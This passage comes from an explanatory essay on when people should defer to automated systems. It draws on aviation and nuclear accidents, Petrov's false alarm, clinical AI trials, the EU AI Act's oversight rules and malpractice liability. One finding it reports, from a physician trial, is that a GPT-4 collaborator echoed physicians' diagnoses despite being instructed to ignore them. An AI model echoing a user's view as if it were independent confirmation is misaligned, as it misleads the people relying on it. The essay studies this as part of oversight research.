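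Twenty years earlier, on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar, which would have detected missiles a few minutes later, found nothing. The satellite system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

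Petrov gave fairly explicit reasons for his decision, although it is often cited as a triumph of human intuition. He compared the alarm with what he knew about nuclear strategy, which the satellites could not take into account. This is close to Lange's exception for relevant facts that a system has probably left out. But the account comes mainly from Petrov himself, years after the event, and he admitted that he had been far from certain. He also had no authority to launch missiles, so his superiors might have stopped a counterattack even if he had reported the warning as genuine.

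Much less is public about the AI decision aids armed forces use now. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by the Lavender system, although they knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. Without logs like those of the Vincennes, outsiders can't work out how often officers approved or rejected wrong targets.

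### Two kinds of failure in the cockpit

A system called MCAS caused two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. It lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times, then handed over to his copilot, who corrected less strongly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

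In March 2019 the same kind of failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. By then Boeing had told pilots how to disconnect the motor that MCAS used, and the crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS lowered the nose once more. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both crews knew something was wrong and tried to overrule the system, so the accidents are weak evidence of excessive deference by pilots. Boeing had already shown that deference when it gave a single sensor so much control over the aircraft.

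Air France Flight 447 failed in almost the opposite way. Over the Atlantic in June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected with an audible warning, as it should when the speed readings disagree. One of the pilots then raised the nose and climbed until the wings could no longer support the aircraft. All 228 people aboard died when it hit the sea, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

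The speed readings had recovered within a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the French investigators found that neither pilot mentioned it. It later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computer treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. So one system had visibly failed, a second was giving a correct warning that the pilots ignored, and the same warning then misled anyone who judged each action by whether the noise stopped. The crash is therefore evidence both for and against deferring to a system's judgment. It also supports practising manual flight, since the pilots had to take over suddenly at high altitude.

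### Deference at the last moment

The US Air Force has installed automatic ground-collision avoidance in F-16s and F-35s, and the system can act without the pilot's agreement. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict where the aircraft is heading. If a crash is imminent, it flies the aircraft away from the ground "at the last instant". It can therefore help a pilot who is disoriented, too focused on a target, or unconscious because of a sharp turn.

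Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona and survived because the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. Because he was unconscious, there was no pilot's judgment to defer to. Pilots can override the system, but it activates only when they have almost no time left to save themselves, so it seldom interferes with a plan that would have worked.

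DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) counts 34 F-16 crashes into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. By May 2020 the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had saved 10 pilots and nine F-16s, according to a message from its co-developer, Lockheed Martin, that Defence Blog reproduced.

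That comes to between one and two aircraft a year since the system entered service in late 2014, compared with about 2.6 crashes a year in the earlier period. The two figures cover different aircraft and amounts of flying, but they suggest that the system prevents a good share of these crashes. A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. *Emergency ground avoidance system integrated into F-35* (Sampson, 2019) reports an estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet. The system was still in use on F-16s in March 2026 (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

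### What separates the cases

Four conditions seem to affect whether deference is wise: how much time people have, whether they have other evidence, how narrow and well tested the system's task is, and whether the system clearly shows when it has failed. The table compares the accidents and Petrov's alarm on three of these.

| Case | Time to act | Other evidence | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
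| Überlingen | 36 seconds | The Boeing's lights at night | None, as TCAS was working |
| Three Mile Island | Over two hours | Falling pressure, a hot pipe | Valve light was misleading |
| Vincennes | Under five minutes | Two frigates' radar | None, as the radar was working |
| Patriot and Tornado | About a minute | Very little | None |
| Petrov | Minutes | Ground radar, knowledge of strategy | None |
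| 737 MAX | Minutes | A second sensor | Several alarms, none naming MCAS |
| Air France 447 | About four minutes | Altitude and pitch readings | Autopilot disconnected with a warning |

The time available for a decision matters less than one might expect. The operators at Three Mile Island persisted in their mistake for hours, while Petrov judged correctly within minutes. A short deadline mainly forces people to choose a rule in advance, and that rule can be wrong. TCAS and Patriot both relied on prompt obedience, but TCAS had been designed for the kind of encounter that occurred over Überlingen, while Patriot's settings were suited to a different war from the one in which it was used.

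Corroborating reports are more useful when they are independent. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported a petty officer's report that the airliner was descending, but the investigation couldn't establish that they had reached this conclusion separately. If they had all heard it from the petty officer, the captain had only one source. The captain of the Sides had his own radar, so his view would have been stronger evidence than theirs.

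A narrow task makes a system much easier to test. TCAS predicts whether two aircraft will come too close, and ground-collision avoidance predicts whether one aircraft will hit the ground. Patriot, by contrast, had to classify unknown objects among thousands of friendly aircraft with imperfect identification equipment. But a narrow task doesn't guarantee safety. MCAS also did only one thing, but Boeing had underestimated what would happen if its sensor failed, and pilots couldn't prepare for a fault in a system they didn't know existed.

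People can also plan for a system that fails openly. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, point out that pilots may not use an automatic landing system outside its certified limits on crosswinds and other conditions. They contrast this with language models, which can give a confident wrong answer with no sign that they have reached their limits. They also cite a rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step or turn it off and fly by hand.

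That rule works only if people notice the problem. Ong and colleagues recount how the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the automatic throttle to maintain their speed while landing at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots had set it up wrongly without realising, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. Air France 447 shows that even an unmistakable signal that the automation has stopped may not be enough if people must still work out what to do next.

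### Why accidents can't settle the argument

Defenders of deference can pick Überlingen and Three Mile Island from this history, and defenders of human judgment can pick Petrov and the Tornado. Collecting more accidents wouldn't resolve the dispute, because a list of accidents leaves out how often people deferred to a system or overrode it without harm.

Suppose crews follow TCAS in 900 of 1,000 dangerous encounters and overrule it in the other 100, and each choice leads to one collision. Overruling would then be nine times as dangerous, with one collision in 100 encounters instead of one in 900. But a list of accidents would make the two choices look equally dangerous, because it would show one collision for each.

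Successful interventions may go largely unrecorded, even when a record could save lives. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They disconnected the motor that was lowering the nose and reached Jakarta safely. Their written report didn't mention disconnecting the motor, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked.

Mistakes that do no harm can disappear in the same way. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio similar to Three Mile Island, and its operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve in time to avoid damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but the warning hadn't reached Three Mile Island when the same thing happened there 18 months later.

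Machines may get more credit than people because their actions are easier to count. When ground-collision avoidance saves an F-16, the computer records the manoeuvre, but a pilot who notices a mountain in time and turns away may soon forget it. Similarly, if a controller resolves a conflict before the collision-avoidance system TCAS needs to act, there is no advisory to count, so a study of advisories starts with the conflicts that controllers didn't resolve in time.

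People also judge an expert's decision by how it turned out. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. If the Americans had launched five, perhaps to destroy Soviet command posts before a larger strike, the same reasoning would have been a disastrous mistake. He deserves credit for weighing the warning against other evidence, and he would have deserved it even if the missiles had been real, though nobody would have given it to him.

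The captain of the Vincennes knew that failing to fire could also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had attacked another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The Stark hadn't fired at the approaching jet. Afterwards the Navy made it clear that commanders didn't have to wait for an attack before defending their ships. If a captain had held his fire in 1988 and the aircraft had turned out to be an F-14, he might have had to explain why he hadn't learned from the Stark.

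The European radar study avoids part of this problem because Michalski and Drozdowski started with advisories rather than accidents. The vertical distance between the aircraft tended to increase when crews followed an advisory correctly and to shrink when they didn't. This is better support for the precedence rule than the story of one collision. But even in data covering nine million flight hours, cases in which a poor response left the aircraft much closer together were too rare for statistically significant conclusions.

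## Ways to divide the judgment, and who is liable

After the Überlingen collision, aviation authorities decided in advance whose judgment would take priority. Researchers are now testing similar arrangements in medicine, including rules for who gives an opinion first and which cases a doctor needs to see.

### Who gives an opinion first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its opinion, and kept or revised their answers.

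Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The baseline of 75% comes from the second group's own answers before they saw the AI's opinion. Their improvement of about 7 points therefore includes anything they would have gained from looking at the case again.

The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%, and neither group of physicians differed significantly from it. But the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of a few points.

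The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer that would affect a patient. Physicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher on these (plausible range 1 to 16). Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI is more persuasive before a physician has formed her own view. That helped in this trial because the AI was usually right. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how badly the same order would mislead physicians when the AI is wrong.

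The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first, but 48% of the time when it had already seen them, despite instructions to ignore them. A physician who sees her own diagnosis on a list produced this way may mistake it for independent confirmation. A hospital can avoid this by running the AI on the case before giving it the physician's answer, much as the German screening programme does with its safety net.

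### Committing to an answer first

A hospital could have doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, as researchers often do in experiments. This would create a record, which most doctors lack, of how accurate each doctor is without the AI and which disagreements with it she gets right. Answering first also gives doctors regular unaided practice.

Physicians in Everett's trial spent an average of 57 seconds more on each case when they answered first, or 92 seconds more once the researchers left out six people who hadn't followed the instructions. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that adds 19 to 31 minutes a day. The hospital may also lose some accuracy on diagnoses and next steps, if the 9-point difference is real.

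Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't seem to make physicians stubborn. Fourteen of the 43 who answered first asked the AI no further questions, but all 14 changed something after reading its opinion. Across the group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A bigger risk on a busy ward is that doctors will type in any plausible diagnosis to see the AI's answer, which would make both the record and the practice worthless.

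### Signals that the advice may be wrong

Ihsan Qazi's first trial found that planted errors misled physicians even after a course on AI. His second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether an on-screen warning would help. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation.

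According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three models rated their confidence at 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the first trial, though the participants were different. The same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so we can't tell which one helped. We also can't tell from the overall score whether they rejected more of the good advice along with the bad.

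The light may work less well in a hospital. Models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes, so they may miss more of each other's natural errors than of the errors researchers plant. Real errors should also be much rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, it gives 40 correct warnings and 5 false ones. If only 5 are wrong, it gives 4 correct warnings and 9 or 10 false ones, and doctors may start to ignore it. It could still be useful, because a doctor who carefully checked only the 14 or so flagged recommendations would have the chance to catch four of the five errors.

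### Whether explanations help

An explanation might let a doctor spot faulty reasoning, or it might make the advice more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

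| Format | AI's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

(The ranges arise because the explanation that came with a diagnosis could itself be right or wrong. Only the last gain is too large to put down to chance.)

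Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the AI's errors. It helped much more than the list of five diagnoses, perhaps because the list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning therefore seems to have improved on a bare diagnosis mainly by making right advice more convincing. The AI was also right about one more case when it gave its reasoning. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when its explanation contained a mistake (94%) than when it didn't (91%), so they may not have checked the reasoning closely.

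Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had a similar result. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled 37.7% of wrong advice when it came with an explanation and 40.0% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Explanations can mislead people even after they have committed to an answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When given written explanations, those with no experience of AI switched in 73.3% of cases where the suggestion was wrong. Those with experience switched in 36.9% of such cases, and in 51.1% of cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong.

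An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive is useful if the system is usually right, but it doesn't replace a warning about cases where the system is wrong. Explanations also take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times as many as its plain ones.

### Splitting the cases

It is hard for a doctor who reviews a very accurate system's answers to avoid changing right ones to wrong ones. Splitting the cases avoids this problem because the system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to the doctor.

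Suppose a system is confident about 700 of 1,000 scans. It gets 99% of those right, while a doctor would get 95% right. On the other 300, the system would get 75% right and the doctor 88%. The system alone would make 82 errors and the doctor alone 71, but giving the system the 700 and the doctor the 300 would reduce the total to 43. This depends on the system's confidence being lower on the scans that are hard for it. It also depends on the doctor staying good at the hard scans when she no longer sees easy ones. If her accuracy on the hard scans fell below about 79%, there would be fewer errors if she read all 1,000 herself.

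Breast screening has the best evidence, but the main trials kept people involved in every case. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the software in Sweden's MASAI trial sent about 90% of mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, which cut reading work by 44%.

Denmark also introduced AI into its screening. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and radiologists had a third less reading to do. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

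AI can also replace one of the two readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists in that study did not see the AI's results when they read the images, so the AI could send a suspicious image to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had noticed anything. This arrangement takes advantage of people and AI tending to make different mistakes, without requiring either to correct the other.

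The German researchers calculated what would happen if software closed the cases it rated as normal, but didn't try it. A programme that did would need a way to notice if the software got worse, and rereading a random sample of the closed cases would work poorly. Radiologists found 20 cancers in the roughly 148,000 examinations that the German software had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,400. At that rate, rereading 2,000 a year would turn up a missed cancer about once every four years, and less than once a year even if the software began to miss three times as many. The programme would learn more by regularly testing the software on old mammograms with known cancers, although this wouldn't reveal a problem with a new scanner.

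### Required unaided practice

Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator with unreliable airspeed readings, the problem that began the Air France 447 disaster. Medicine has no general equivalent. Some doctors want hospitals to schedule regular work without AI, but this may not be enough. Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study already worked without AI on some days, and their unaided detection still fell, though the cause is uncertain.

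Turning AI off so that doctors can practise unaided also puts patients at risk. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, as trials suggest, a clinic that turned it off for 100 of 1,000 colonoscopies would miss adenomas in about eight more patients.

Radiologists could practise on stored images instead. Reading 40 old mammograms would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, the median time for images with no tag in the German study. If the outcomes were known, radiologists would also get the quick, clear feedback that ordinary screening doesn't give them. The set could include images the software had got wrong. Such practice would be harder to arrange for colonoscopy, because doctors can learn from recordings to spot a growth but not to move the camera to where they can see it.

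### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and medicine. The official text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
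- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law waives this for purposes such as policing or border control.

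None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for many high-risk uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including much medical software, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission may relax some requirements for these products if other laws protect people equally well. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

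*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the law asks providers only to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Qazi's first trial suggests that awareness alone gives little protection, though a provider might think a warning in the manual was enough. Over-reliance also depends on things a provider can't control, such as workload. Employers have to choose competent overseers, but Article 14 doesn't make them responsible for awareness of the bias.

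Enforcement will be difficult too. To prove that an overseer deferred too readily, a regulator has to know what the right decision was, and a single bad decision isn't enough to show a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will encourage people to overrule systems too often, because the employer and the people affected would bear the consequences. The law mentions only the bias toward deferring, not algorithm aversion. Judges who behaved like those in the bail study could have the override power that Article 14 calls for and still make worse decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people use AI, and to hold both providers and employers accountable.

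### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that the doctor did not act as a reasonable doctor would have. Most such cases settle privately or take years, so researchers ask volunteers to judge invented ones.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a non-standard dose five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

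Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised standard dose, doctor gave it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
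| AI advised high dose, doctor gave it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| AI advised high dose, doctor gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| AI advised standard dose, doctor gave high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

The Americans in 2020 gave the AI's advice more weight than standard practice. Whichever dose the doctor chose, her rating was 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised her rating by only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. By 2023 these differences had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. Perhaps people had become more used to hearing about AI's mistakes, but the question's wording had also changed slightly.

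A doctor who agrees with the AI on standard care is fairly safe from liability. If the AI recommends something unusual, rejecting its advice doesn't clearly protect her, because Americans in 2023 judged doctors who followed such advice and doctors who rejected it about equally.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a different kind of mistake, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When jurors heard nothing about AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when they heard that an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when they heard that the AI had found it.

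When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear was wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people assume AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise.

The order of opinions also matters in court. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same team, in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

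Liability can therefore lead doctors to defer to the system. Each of the 1,156 alerts that German radiologists dismissed could count against the radiologist if a tumour appeared later. A needless recall is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so a cautious radiologist might accept an alert that she believes is false. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that this caution leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients.

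Liability can also discourage doctors from consulting AI at all. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, built a mathematical model of a doctor who decides whether to use AI before choosing a treatment. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that Dai's modelling found doctors less likely to use AI when they are unsure. One plausible reason is that the AI may contradict the treatment a doctor would otherwise choose, and she would then have to defend herself against its answer in court. A doctor who fears this may avoid asking for its advice when it would be most useful, but follow it against her own judgment once she has seen it.

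*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. It cites a recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, with a reason beyond the fact that the system gave it. These notes would help a doctor defend a sensible decision to overrule the system.

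### Whether a person must be answerable

When AI only advises, most legal experts hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Many people think this is right. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right, and software can't lose its licence or feel ashamed. Responsibility may also make people more careful. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability for outcomes among the factors that affect automation bias.

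Critics reply that a reviewer may have responsibility without much control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Shefali Patil, a management professor quoted in Medical Economics, says AI is shifting liability onto physicians and "forcing them to flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain."

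Suppose a doctor reviews 200 AI recommendations a day, 1% of them are wrong, and she catches half of the errors. She is doing well, but she still approves about one wrong recommendation each working day, or about 220 a year. In each case, a lawyer could show that she had the chance to stop it. If she takes the blame every time, the hospital has little reason to reduce her workload and the developer has less reason to fix the system.

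Accountability requires that someone answer for the system's errors, but not necessarily the reviewer. It is fair to blame her if she had enough time, could see the relevant evidence and was free to overrule the system. A radiologist who looked carefully at a region the system marked and dismissed it can reasonably be asked to defend that decision. If she had only a few seconds for each image, the hospital that set the pace should answer for the result. The developer should answer for faults that neither she nor the hospital could have noticed.

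Holding hospitals liable could lead some to forbid their staff from ever overruling the system, because a dismissed warning looks worse in court than a needless test. Courts could reduce this risk by asking whether the hospital had measured how often its staff were right to overrule the system, and by telling jurors the system's error rates.

When software closes a case by itself, there is no reviewer to blame. If it clears a mammogram that shows a tumour, the woman can hold only the screening programme and the manufacturer liable. Whoever decided how confident the software had to be before it could close a case, and whoever was responsible for checking its results afterwards, had far more control over the outcome than a radiologist who clicks "approve" all day.
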